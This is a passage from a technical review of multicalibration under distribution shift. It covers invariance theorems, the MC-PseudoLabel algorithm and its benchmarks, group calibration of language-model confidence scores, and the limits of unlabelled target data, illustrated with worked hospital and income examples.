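But the shadow-only predictor isn't the best one for the new hospital. Its squared error is 0.19, while a predictor fitted to that hospital's data would also use the reversed mark and have an error of 0.08. Predicting 0.5 for everyone also satisfies the guarantee, with an error of 0.25. The same paper's bound for covariate shift compared a predictor with the best possible one on each target. Under concept shift, the best predictor differs from target to target, so no single predictor can be close to all of them.

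### Multicalibration and invariance, approximately

Wald and colleagues showed that exact calibration on every domain is equivalent to invariance, up to a relabelling. Wu and colleagues prove a version that allows for error. They call a predictor approximately invariant with slack $\beta$ if, in every domain, no other function of the same summary $\Phi(X)$ lowers the squared error by more than $\beta$. The class contains one density ratio $p_e/p_S$ for each domain $e$, where the source $S$ is the pooled data. $D$ is the smallest domain's share of the pool.

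- If the multicalibration error is at most $\alpha$, the predictor is invariant with slack $2\sqrt\alpha$.
- If the predictor is invariant with slack $\alpha$, its multicalibration error is at most $\sqrt{\alpha/D}$.

A short calculation gives both directions. Let $b_e(v)=\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid f(X)=v]-v$ be the calibration error at $v$ in domain $e$, and let $r_e(v)$ be the ratio of the prediction's frequency in that domain to its frequency in the pool. The error that the audit finds at $v$ is $r_e(v)\,b_e(v)$. The multicalibration error and the largest gain from relabelling in domain $e$ are therefore

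$$M_e=\mathbb{E}_S[\,r_e^2\,b_e^2\,],\qquad G_e=\mathbb{E}_e[\,b_e^2\,]=\mathbb{E}_S[\,r_e\,b_e^2\,].$$

Since $b_e$ lies between −1 and 1, $G_e\le\mathbb{E}_S[\,r_e\lvert b_e\rvert\,]\le\sqrt{M_e}$. Conversely, a domain that makes up at least a fraction $D$ of the pool has $r_e\le1/D$, so $M_e\le G_e/D$. Both bounds are at least as strong as the theorem's when $\alpha\le D$. They also correct a mistake in the published proof of the theorem's second part, which uses a factor of $1/\sqrt D$ where the paper's lemma gives $1/D$.

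The first part also requires that different values of the summary always get different predictions. Otherwise, the summary could consist of both the shadow and the mark while the predictor used only the shadow. The predictor would be perfectly multicalibrated, but at each hospital some other function of the same summary would be more accurate.

Wu and colleagues point out that their theorem needs multicalibration on only one source. With hospitals, this doesn't reduce the data required, since an analyst can't estimate $p_e/p_S$ without knowing which hospital each case came from. The main advantage is that the class can also contain density ratios for unobserved populations.

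### How large the class can be

It is tempting to protect against every conceivable shift by putting as many functions as possible into the class. With features alone, this is harmless in principle, because the true probabilities pass every test. With outcomes, two simple functions are already too many. If the class contains $h=1$ and $h(x,y)=y$, the two conditions are

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=v]=v\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}[Y^2\mid f(X)=v]=v\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=v]=v^2 .$$

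Together, the constant function and $h=y$ require the outcome to have zero variance among cases with the same prediction, so every prediction must equal the outcome. For yes/no outcomes, $h=y$ is proportional to the density ratio of a population in which everyone has the disease. The only calibrated prediction in that population is 1, which is wrong for the source population. The contradiction requires both functions, because predicting 1 for everybody passes the test for $h=y$ alone, as $Y(Y-1)$ is zero for any yes/no outcome. Wu and colleagues overlooked this in their preprint and added the constant function in the published version.

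They then ask which functions a given predictor can satisfy. If $f$ is calibrated on the source,

$$\mathbb{E}_S[\,h(X,Y)(Y-v)\mid f(X)=v\,]=\mathrm{Cov}_S\big(h(X,Y),Y\mid f(X)=v\big),$$

so $h$ passes if it is uncorrelated with the outcome among cases with the same prediction. Sums and multiples of such functions pass too, so the functions that pass form a linear space. Adding a constant to any bounded function and rescaling it gives a positive function with average 1, which is the density ratio of some population. The largest feasible class for $f$ is therefore the span of all density ratios $p/p_S$ for which $f$ stays calibrated on the population $p$.

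The hospital example has eight combinations of shadow, mark and diagnosis, so a group function is a list of eight numbers. The theorem is for continuous data, but the same algebra works here. The covariance condition gives one equation for each predicted value. A predictor that uses both features has four predicted values, so its largest class has $8-4=4$ dimensions and contains only functions of the features. The shadow-only predictor has two predicted values, so its class has six dimensions, and it includes the density ratios of all three hospitals. Predicting 0.5 for everyone leaves seven dimensions and excludes only functions correlated with the diagnosis, such as the density ratio for a change in the overall disease rate.

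| Features used | Squared error, pooled data | Functions of those features | Shifts in the remaining features | Largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow and mark | 0.11 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Shadow | 0.19 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| None | 0.25 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Wu and colleagues divide the class into two parts, which correspond to the two middle columns. Both parts contain the constant functions, so the total is one less than their sum. A predictor multicalibrated on the first part is at least as accurate on the source as the best predictor that uses only the chosen features. The second part contains the density ratios for changes in the other features, given the chosen features and the outcome. A predictor multicalibrated on this part is invariant across all domains that differ only by such changes. Using more features enlarges the first part and shrinks the second, so a predictor has to give up some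 invariance to gain accuracy.

The trade-off can also reduce calibration within ordinary groups. Among patients with both a shadow and a mark, the shadow-only predictor gives a 0.75 probability of disease, but in the pooled data 94% have it. An audit of marked patients would find this error, and correcting it would make the predictor depend on the mark again. A hospital can't have predictions that are calibrated for marked patients now and remain calibrated when the relation between the mark and the disease changes.

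*Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026) gives an exact limit for the most extreme concept shift, in which the outcomes may change in any way while the features keep their distribution. The predictor is refitted to the new outcomes, but it uses only a fixed summary $Z$ of the features. In the worst case, its multicalibration error for a group $c$, scaled by the group's share, is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(c(X)\mid Z)]$. If the summary contains only the shadow, this error for marked patients is 0.13 in the pooled data and could rise to $0.675\times0.325=0.22$. The error is zero under every possible change only if the summary fully determines group membership.

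### MC-PseudoLabel

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, MC-PseudoLabel, starts from an ordinary trained model. The analyst first turns the domain labels into group functions. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p_e(x,y)}{p_S(x,y)}=\frac{P_S(e\mid x,y)}{P_S(e)},$$

so it is enough to train a classifier that guesses a case's domain from its features and its outcome. The group functions are all weighted sums of the classifier's probabilities. In the hospital example, a patient whose mark contradicts the diagnosis comes from hospital 2 with probability 2/3. Dividing by that hospital's share of one half gives the weight 1.33 from before. Each pass of the algorithm then has four steps:

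1. Round the model's predictions, so that the cases fall into bins.
2. In each bin, fit a linear regression of the outcome on the group functions.
3. Use the fitted value of each case as its new label, called a pseudolabel.
4. Retrain the model to predict the pseudolabels from the features alone.

The algorithm stops when the gap between the squared error of the rounded predictions and that of the pseudolabels no longer shrinks.

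Step 4 is necessary because the pseudolabels depend on the outcome, which is unknown for new cases. If the group functions used only the features, the pseudolabels could be used directly as the new predictions, and the procedure would reduce to LSBoost, an earlier boosting algorithm.

To see how the steps remove a spurious feature, suppose that income $Y$ equals an education score $X_1$ plus noise, and that rent $X_2$ equals income plus noise. The score and both noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The best predictor on the source is $0.5X_1+0.5X_2$. The only group function is $x_2-y$, the difference between rent and income. In the first pass, the pseudolabel is $0.6X_1+0.6Y$. This depends on income instead of rent, but the retrained model still uses rent to help predict income, so the new predictor is $0.9X_1+0.3X_2$. The last column of the table is for a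 new region where rent is pure noise, again with variance 1.

| | Weight on education | Weight on rent | Squared error, source | Squared error, new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Pass 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| Pass 2 | 1.03 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Pass 3 | 1.04 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The error on the source doubles, so the proof that MCBoost stops, which relies on a steadily falling squared error, doesn't apply here. Wu and colleagues instead prove convergence for a special case. The features and the outcome must be jointly normal, with none of them an exact linear combination of the others. The starting model must be the best predictor on the source, there must be no rounding, and retraining must be able to fit any function. The group functions must be the linear functions in the second part of the feasible class,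 so the choice of class already distinguishes stable features from spurious ones. Group functions from a domain classifier are not guaranteed to make this distinction.

In this special case, each pass eventually multiplies the spurious weights by the squared correlation between the outcome and the spurious features among cases with the same stable features. The squared correlation is 0.5 in the example, so the weight on rent eventually halves with each pass. If the correlation were 0.99, its square would be about 0.98, and halving the weight would take about 35 passes. The algorithm is therefore slowest when the spurious feature is most informative on the training data.

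Even without these assumptions, an analyst can check the result using the final gap in squared error. If that gap is at most $\alpha/B$, the multicalibration error on the training data is at most $\alpha$ for every group function whose square never exceeds $B$. But the algorithm stops when the gap no longer shrinks, and the gap can still be large at that point. For example, if the class contains $h=1$ and $h=y$, the pseudolabels equal the outcomes, the gap never shrinks, and the algorithm returns its initial model.

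### Income, poverty and ship power

For the income test, Wu and colleagues trained models on Californians working in science, protective services and education, and tested them on people in the military. The second test, PovertyMap, is to estimate a poverty index from satellite images. Its two domains are urban and rural areas, and the test images come from countries not in the training data. The score is the lower of the urban and rural correlations between predicted and actual values.

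The researchers tried each method with 20 random settings of its tuning parameters. They then selected a model by its average performance either on held-out cases from the training domains or on labelled target cases, which an analyst usually lacks. The table gives standard errors in brackets, from three repetitions for income and five data splits for poverty. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst training domain.

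| Method | Income error, selected on training domains | Income error, selected on target | Poverty correlation, selected on training domains | Poverty correlation, selected on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.487 (0.009) | 0.452 (0.012) | 0.48 (0.06) | 0.49 (0.07) |
| Invariant risk minimization | 0.466 (0.002) | 0.465 (0.002) | 0.38 (0.07) | 0.45 (0.08) |
| Group DRO | 0.481 (0.035) | 0.433 (0.013) | 0.38 (0.15) | 0.42 (0.12) |
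| CLOvE | 0.455 (0.005) | 0.450 (0.005) | 0.46 (0.09) | 0.51 (0.06) |
| MC-PseudoLabel | 0.428 (0.009) | 0.411 (0.011) | 0.50 (0.06) | 0.50 (0.06) |
| Ordinary training on target data | – | 0.332 (0.001) | – | 0.71 (0.05) |

The income result is the strongest. With model selection that used no target labels, MC-PseudoLabel had an error 12% lower than ordinary training, which closes 38% of the gap to a model trained on military data. CLOvE, the next-best method, closed 21%. The difference of 0.027 is about 2.6 times its standard error if the runs are independent. With model selection on target data, the closest method was Group DRO, and the difference of 0.022 was only about 1.3 standard errors. The repetitions vary only the tuning and the random seeds, so they can't show whether the gain would recur in an occupation other than the military.

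The correlation with hours is −0.30 in the military, far from its values in the training occupations. If the occupations had the same means and variances and differed only in this correlation, matching the military with science and education would take 4.24 times the science population minus 3.24 times the education population. Small calibration errors in the training occupations could then grow by a factor of up to 7.5.

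On PovertyMap, the advantage over ordinary training is 0.02, with a standard error of 0.06 for each method. Since the methods share the same five splits, comparing them split by split might be more precise, but the paper doesn't report this. The gain is small, probably because a satellite image usually shows whether a place is urban or rural. The outcome then adds little to the domain classifier's prediction, so the group functions depend almost entirely on the image. The best source predictor already passes tests based on features alone, which leaves the algorithm little to correct.

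The published numbers for income and ships are the same as in the preprint. For PovertyMap, when models were selected on the target domain, Wu and colleagues first reported a correlation of 0.51 for MC-PseudoLabel, equal to CLOvE's. The published table lowers it to 0.50, slightly below CLOvE. CLOvE depends much more on how the model is selected, and its correlation fell to 0.42 when they chose the model that did best on its worst training domain. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the strength of CLOvE's calibration penalty, whose best value depends on the shift. Invariant risk minimization did worse than ordinary training on PovertyMap under every selection rule. This is consistent with *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), which found that IRMv1 doesn't reliably achieve invariance and can overfit to a small number of training domains.

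The third test predicts the power consumption of a merchant ship at times and wind speeds unlike those in the training data. There are no domain labels, so the group functions have to come from somewhere else. Wu and colleagues assume that cases from a hidden minority are those on which a simple reference model makes large errors, and they use

$$h(x,y)=\lambda_M\,(f_{\text{ref}}(x)-y)^2+\lambda_S ,$$

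where $\lambda_M$ and $\lambda_S$ are fitted weights. The error was 1.61 megawatts (standard error 0.20), compared with 1.92 for ordinary training and 1.69 for the two best rivals. With selection on the target, one of those rivals reached 1.49 and MC-PseudoLabel 1.52. All of these differences are small relative to the standard errors. It is also unclear how much concept shift the data contain, because a physical simulation based on the recorded inputs produced the power labels.

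The ship data do support the claim that the method is easier to tune. Across tuning settings and repetitions, MC-PseudoLabel's error on the training distribution explained 96% of the variation in its error on the target, compared with 50% to 74% for the other methods. An analyst who picks the MC-PseudoLabel model with the lowest error on the training distribution would therefore usually get a good one for the target. In a simulation with one spurious feature, most competing methods did well only within a narrow range of penalty strengths. MC-PseudoLabel, which has no penalty to set, roughly matched their best results. It still requires choosing a domain classifier and a number of bins, which the researchers fixed in advance.

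The theory is about calibration, but none of these tests measures calibration in the target. Squared error mixes calibration with accuracy. The correlation used for PovertyMap can't detect miscalibration, since doubling every prediction or adding a constant leaves it unchanged. A direct test would fit a relabelling on labelled target cases and report how much the relabelling lowers the error.

### From regression to classification

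Wu and colleagues tested only numerical outcomes and left classification to future work, though part of the theory already extends to it. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that, for a broad family of losses, predictions are multicalibrated if and only if no relabelling within a group helps. But the groups in that result depend only on the features, as do those in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), which treats yes/no outcomes with partially informative labels. *Multicalibration Boosting* covers the logistic loss commonly used for classification, but its audited functions may depend only on the features and the prediction, not on the outcome.

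These results therefore don't protect against concept shift. Guy and colleagues list the out-of-distribution guarantee of Wu and colleagues among the benefits of good multicalibration, but under concept shift, a good score on feature-defined groups does not by itself secure that guarantee.

Using MC-PseudoLabel unchanged for classification can fail even in the two-feature hospital example, if it starts from the predictor fitted to both features. Everyone in a bin then has the same shadow and the same mark, so knowing whether the mark contradicts the diagnosis is enough to determine the diagnosis. The regression in step 2 fits perfectly, the pseudolabels equal the diagnoses, and retraining returns the same predictor. The gap stays at 0.11, and the algorithm stops with a predictor that misclassifies 90% of patients at the new hospital. The shadow-only predictor would pass every test in the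 class, but the algorithm never reaches it from this start. In the education and rent example, people with the same prediction still have different rents, so the group function doesn't determine their incomes. A classifier with many features may also put varied cases in the same bin, and the algorithm could then make progress.

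## Confidence scores of large image and language models

To calibrate an image or language model on groups, researchers first have to construct the groups. A hospital record has a column for age, which an analyst can use to check the predictions for patients over 65, but photographs and questions typed to a language model have no such columns. For a language model, each case is a question together with the model's answer. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right, and the prediction is a confidence score, the estimated probability that the answer is right.

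### Groups for text and images

The simplest groups come from information that accompanies the data or appears in the text. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, grouped tissue images by hospital and slide, online comments by the religion, race or gender they mention, and Amazon reviews by words such as "expensive" and "garbage".

For a multilingual model, language is an obvious choice of domain. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that confidence scores for English are best calibrated when read from the last layer, but for nearly all other languages a somewhat earlier layer works better. One of the paper's methods therefore chooses the layers separately for each language.

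Often no such labels exist. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) tried two ways of creating them. The first is to cluster the questions. An encoder turns each question into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a second program compresses it to 20 numbers. A standard clustering method then groups the questions using these numbers and the model's initial confidence score. A statistical criterion that penalizes extra clusters determines how many to keep.

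The second way is to have a language model annotate the questions. Detommaso and colleagues showed a model questions from their datasets and asked it to devise overlapping categories. It produced 23, including geometry, common misconceptions and hypothetical scenarios. They then asked the model which categories each question belonged to. These groups are easier to understand than clusters, but every new question requires another call to the model, and the annotations can be wrong.

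*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) also includes the model's written reasoning in each case, so a group can depend on how the model reached its answer.

However they are defined, groups are useful only if answers with the same confidence are right more often in some groups than in others. The system must also be able to assign each new question to its group.

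### Language-model confidence by topic

Detommaso and colleagues tested four language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on six collections of questions. For their main results, they asked a model whether an answer was true or false, then divided the probability it gave to the word "True" by the total it gave to "True" and "False". If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is $0.6/0.8=0.75$. Most questions came with several possible answers, and they kept the one with the highest score.

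The usual correction overfitted, because a single topic within a narrow band of scores may contain only a few answers. Their own algorithm, IGLB (iterative grouped linear binning), makes three changes:

1. It checks all answers in a group with scores above some value, or all those below it, instead of a narrow band. These sets contain more answers, so their averages are less noisy. Any band is the difference between two such sets, so a predictor with no error on the sets has none on the bands.
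2. It rescales the scores in the set with a fitted logistic curve instead of adding a constant.
3. It stops when the chosen set is too small or when the squared error on separate validation data no longer falls.

The first change accounts for most of the improvement. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it reduced the squared error of the usual correction from 0.305 to 0.204. Adding only the second change raised the error to 0.342.

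The table shows squared errors averaged over the four language models. "One curve" means fitting a single logistic curve to all scores, without groups. The last two columns use the clusters as groups.

| Questions | No correction | One curve | Usual group correction | IGLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
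| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the single curve. IGLB lowered the error by at most another 0.004, and the usual group correction did worse than the single curve on every collection. The choice of initial score mattered more. For MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, Detommaso and colleagues also tried a score based on the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. With that score, a single curve reached an error of 0.208, compared with 0.225 for IGLB with the true-or-false score.

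The corrected scores on MathQA, though calibrated, probably reflected little more than how often the models were right overall. Four of the correction methods, including IGLB and the single curve, each classified 77.8% of answers correctly as right or wrong. If 22.2% of the answers were right, giving every answer a score of 0.222 would produce the same accuracy and the same squared error of 0.173.

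Detommaso and colleagues also measured calibration within 16 MMLU topics, this time using the model's annotations as groups. They report squared gaps between score and accuracy, and the figures here are the square roots. For law, the typical gap fell from 36 percentage points to 10 with a single curve and 9 with IGLB. Over all 16 topics, it fell from 30 points to 16 with the single curve and 15 with IGLB. IGLB did better than the single curve on every topic, though often only slightly, and both made calibration worse on miscellaneous questions.

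It is also unclear how much the groups contributed. A third method, which only added a term for each annotated group to the logistic curve, had squared errors within 0.0004 of the single curve's on every topic. IGLB's small advantage may therefore come largely from correcting high and low scores separately.

### When ordinary training is enough

The main objection to this extra step, from Hansen and colleagues, is that a well-trained model often has little error left to correct within groups. They used five tables of personal data (11,000 to 196,000 records each), two text collections and two image collections (200,000 to 456,000 cases each). They defined 9 to 20 groups in each dataset and ran group-calibration algorithms more than 45,000 times.

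The experiments used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Part of the training set had to be held back for the correction, because a neural network often fits its training cases so closely that no group errors are visible there. The experiments on tabular data tried holding back nine shares, from none to all of the training set, while those on text and images tried none, 20% and 40%.

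The next table gives the calibration error in the worst group, in percentage points. The measure is a version of ECE that smooths over neighbouring predictions instead of using bins. The 2018 algorithm is by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, and the 2023 algorithms are a family by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao.

| Data and model | No correction | Isotonic regression | 2018 algorithm | 2023 algorithms |
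|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits, neural network | 8.6 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Medical visits, naive Bayes | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 15.5 |
| Income, logistic regression | 6.3 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Toxic comments, DistilBERT | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Product reviews, ResNet-56 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 8.1 |

Neural networks and random forests gained little from group calibration on most of the tabular datasets. Naive Bayes, a simple method that often gives extreme probabilities, gained a lot, but isotonic regression achieved most of that gain without using groups. On text and images, the 2018 algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. In one of these, it reduced the error of a pretrained image model for detecting tumours from 7 points to 2.

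On the medical visits data, the 2018 algorithm's figures are identical for all six kinds of model, including an accuracy of 83.5%. Hansen and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest worst-group error on validation data. One setting reserved the entire training set for the correction and replaced the model with a constant 0.5. This setting was evidently chosen every time, so the figures don't show how the algorithm corrects a trained model. The accuracy was also little better than the roughly 83.1% achieved by predicting "few visits" for everyone. On the income data, the same selection rule cut the neural network's accuracy from 81.2% to 61.5%.

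The main objection to correction is that ordinary training of neural networks usually comes close to the best available combination of accuracy and group calibration, as Hansen and colleagues found when they plotted the results of every setting. Correction did help on mortgage data, but it lowered accuracy by about two percentage points because it left fewer cases for training. Trying all the settings took one to two hours for 100,000 held-back cases, and the best setting varied between datasets.

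Ordinary training does well on tabular data partly because the model receives the features that define the groups. If a linear regression includes an indicator for a group, its average error in that group is zero on the training data. For the images, Hansen and colleagues defined groups from records that the model did not receive, which may be why more error remained. They instead attribute the better results on text and images to the larger amount of data.

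The objection is to the extra correction step rather than the theory. A predictor that is already calibrated on a group needs no correction there, and the transfer guarantees apply to it however it was trained. But the guarantees cover only shifts that can be described in terms of the groups that were checked. A model that is well calibrated on 15 groups chosen in advance may still be poorly calibrated on one that nobody checked.

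### Group calibration in deployed systems

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction that runs on hundreds of Meta's models. The engineer lists features, such as age and country, and doesn't need to define any groups. MCGrad gives these features and the model's prediction to gradient-boosted trees. The trees can split on both, so they can find errors such as scores near 0.8 being too high for young users in one country. Correcting the predictions changes who has a score near 0.8, so MCGrad repeats the process until the loss on validation data stops falling. On 6 of 11 public datasets, stopping after one round left more than twice as much group error as the full process.

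Tax and colleagues state that their results contradict the finding that isotonic regression is often good enough. On the groups that Hansen and colleagues defined, MCGrad reduced the group error of a logistic regression by an average of 54%, compared with 16% for isotonic regression. With a large set of automatically generated groups, the reductions were 56% for MCGrad and 10% for isotonic regression.

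These results conflict with the objection less than they appear to. Tax and colleagues divide each group's error by the amount expected from chance, so their score measures the strength of the evidence for miscalibration. With a million cases and predictions near 0.5, the chance error is about 0.0005. The average score before correction, 29, would then correspond to an error of only 1.5 percentage points on the population-weighted scale of Guy and colleagues. Some of the improvement also probably comes from adding a more flexible model, because the starting model, logistic regression, misses interactions that trees can learn.

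Meta's production tests are more convincing on this point because 27 of the models already used boosted trees and a logistic rescaling of their scores. MCGrad did significantly better on live traffic for 24 of them. It also improved the ranking of cases for 24 models, which logistic rescaling cannot do because it leaves their order unchanged. MCGrad must therefore have used information that the original models missed. But these online results don't include calibration within groups.

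On a second platform, MCGrad reduced ECE for 86% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 54%. For the worst tenth of the models, ECE rose by at least 7.6%. In a later round with 65 models, it rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse on various measures and attributed most of the declines to engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data that clearly came from different populations. Such a mismatch may be a mistake in an evaluation, but it also occurs when a model moves to a new population. The validation check can't prevent this failure, because the validation data come from the original population.

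### New questions from old topics

Most of these results come from tests on new cases drawn from the same data. Detommaso and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the questions to calibration and 20% to testing, so the test contained the same topics in about the same proportions. They note that their guarantees hold only for questions distributed like those used for calibration. Wald and colleagues had used a collection of tissue images to test performance on an unseen hospital. Hansen and colleagues used images from the same collection but shuffled the preset split, so every hospital could appear in both training and testing.

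Meta's live tests come closer to a real distribution shift because the cases arrived after the models had been trained. But Tax and colleagues don't report how calibration changed over time after a correction was fitted, and comparing the two rounds on the second platform doesn't show this because they were separate evaluations. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad could make predictions worse if the relation between features and outcome changes, and they haven't tested it on text or images.

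Other studies test language models on unseen datasets, but without calibrating groups. *CALIBER* (2026) uses mathematics questions to train a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. On the science questions of GPQA and the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, the method had a lower ECE than the best method that states confidence only once, for both model sizes tested. On a third dataset, SimpleQA, the models were right only about 5% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.05 would also have a low ECE.

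There is therefore little evidence that group calibration keeps a language model's confidence reliable on new topics. It would be easy to test this directly with existing data. One could calibrate on all but one of the MMLU topics, test on the remaining topic, repeat this for each topic, and compare the results with those from a single calibration curve.

### Answering only when confidence is high

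Many systems use confidence to decide who or what handles a question. For example, a system might answer when its confidence is at least 0.8 and otherwise hand the question to a person. If the scores are calibrated, at most 20% of the system's answers will be wrong. In other systems, a small language model passes difficult questions to a larger one. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) studies these systems and cites earlier findings that confidence is often less reliable outside English.

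Detommaso and colleagues mention two topics, American state capitals and citations to academic papers, on which a language model's accuracy should differ greatly. In the following example, 80% of the calibration questions are about capitals and 20% about citations. The model gives a high raw score to half of the questions on each topic and a low score to the rest.

| Share of right answers | Capitals | Citations | Both topics, calibration mix |
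|---|---|---|---|
| High raw score | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Low raw score | 70% | 20% | 60% |

Ordinary calibration turns the high raw score into a confidence of 0.9 and the low one into 0.6, which is correct for the mix of topics in the calibration data. The system therefore answers every question with a high raw score. Calibrating within each topic gives high-scoring questions about citations a confidence of only 0.7, so the system answers only the high-scoring questions about capitals.

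Now suppose the mix reverses, so that 80% of the questions are about citations. The accuracy in each cell of the table stays the same.

| Per 1,000 questions | Answered by the system | Wrong answers | Error rate | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration, old mix | 500 | 50 | 10% | 500 |
| Ordinary calibration, new mix | 500 | 125 | 25% | 500 |
| Calibration by topic, old mix | 400 | 20 | 5% | 600 |
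| Calibration by topic, new mix | 100 | 5 | 5% | 900 |

With ordinary calibration, the error rate rises from 10% to 25%, above the 20% limit the threshold was supposed to ensure. The number of questions sent to people doesn't change, so staff would notice nothing unusual. With calibration by topic, the error rate stays at 5%, but people have to handle 900 questions instead of 600. An organization that can't provide the extra staff may be tempted to lower the threshold, which would remove the protection.

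The calculation assumes that the system always recognizes the topic. Suppose it mistakes a tenth of the citation questions for questions about capitals, both during calibration and afterwards. The error rate among the questions it answers is then 5.6% in the old mix and 12.1% in the new one. This is still much better than with ordinary calibration, but the error rate again depends on the mix.

A topic missing from the calibration data can do more damage. Suppose 20% of the new questions are about capitals, 70% are about citations and 10% are about court rulings. The system assigns the questions about court rulings to the capitals group because it has no better match. Half of them get a high raw score, and only half of the answers to those are right. The system's error rate rises from 5% to 20%, although it still assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every answer it gives.

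## What unlabelled data from the target can and cannot show

A hospital that adopts a predictor usually has its own patients' records before it knows their outcomes. These unlabelled records show how its patients differ from those in the source, but not whether patients with the same records have the same risk in both places.

### Two hospitals with identical records

Suppose technicians at a new hospital mark half of the X-rays, and the marked patients are either exactly those with the disease or exactly those without it. The unlabelled records are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these records and the source data must produce the same predictor for both.

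If the predictor gives yes/no answers, its error rates in the two versions add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. If it gives probabilities, let $a$ be the disease rate among patients with prediction $v$ in the first version. The rate in the second version is $1-a$, and the two calibration errors satisfy

$$\lvert a-v\rvert+\lvert 1-a-v\rvert\;\ge\;\lvert 1-2v\rvert .$$

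A predictor that outputs only 0.9 and 0.1 therefore has ECEs in the two versions that add up to at least 0.8, so its ECE is at least 0.4 in one of them. Predicting 0.5 for everyone is calibrated in both versions, but nobody can certify a more informative predictor for both.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved general results of this kind. Their learner has labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and they consider three assumptions:

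- covariate shift;
- similar features in source and target, as judged by the sets on which two classifiers from a chosen class disagree;
- a classifier in that class with a low error on both populations.

Earlier work had shown that the last two together are enough for learning. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift with only one of the other two is not enough. For any learner and any sample sizes, some target satisfies both assumptions, yet the learner has at least a one-half probability of an error of 50% or more on it.

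Covariate shift helps so little because it doesn't constrain cases that occur in only one population. Suppose a measurement takes whole values from 1 to 1,000, and the source contains only odd values and the target only even ones. Any range of values contains the same share of both populations to within 0.2 percentage points. Covariate shift also holds, since no value occurs in both. Yet everyone in the source could be healthy and everyone in the target ill. The earlier transfer theorems exclude this case by assuming that a density ratio exists. But Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving the even values a tiny share of the source would hardly change the problem, presumably because a sample of ordinary size would rarely include them.

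### Why features alone can't confirm covariate shift

Another pair of examples from the same paper differ only in whether covariate shift holds. In a version with simple numbers, people in the source are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all of them have the outcome except those between 0.7 and 0.9. The target contains only people above 0.9. The learner must choose a cutoff and predict the outcome for everyone below it.

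Ordinary training chooses a cutoff of 0.7, which misclassifies 10% of the source. Reweighting the source to match the target moves the cutoff to 1. If covariate shift holds, everyone in the target has the outcome, so reweighting makes no errors and ordinary training is always wrong. If instead nobody in the target has the outcome, the results are reversed. The learner has the same data in both cases. As *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) also concludes, checking an assumption like covariate shift requires labels from both populations.

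This problem also arises with more ordinary shifts. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) compares covariate shift with label shift, in which the share of people with the outcome changes but the features of people with and without it do not. In the two-feature example, the new hospital where only 20% of patients had the disease is a case of label shift. The share of patients with a shadow is 35% there and 50% in the source, but covariate shift could produce the same change.

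| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Disease rate, all patients | 42.5% | 20% |
| Disease rate, patients with a shadow | 75% | 43% |
| Disease rate, patients without a shadow | 25% | 8% |
| Accuracy of diagnosis by the shadow | 75% | 75% |
| ECE of the shadow-only predictor | 0 | 0.225 |

Even a correct estimate of accuracy wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the explanations differ only in calibration. In Garg and colleagues' example, which has normally distributed features, the error rate differs too. They prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on the target can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift determine the target's outcome probabilities.

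With such assumptions, often unstated, unlabelled data can be useful. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the model's error rate on the source. They then use the share of target cases below that threshold to estimate the error rate in the target. On image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. A hospital could compare the estimated accuracy with the model's average confidence to detect general overconfidence. But Garg and colleagues stress that every such method must fail under some shifts.

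### Patients the source never contained

For patients with no counterparts in the source, the density ratio doesn't exist, and even assuming covariate shift doesn't constrain their outcomes. Suppose the source study excluded children, who make up 10% of the new hospital's patients. Even if the predictor correctly estimates an average risk of 0.20 for the adults, the overall rate could be anywhere from $0.9\times0.2=0.18$ to $0.18+0.10=0.28$. The width of this range always equals the share of patients the source doesn't cover.

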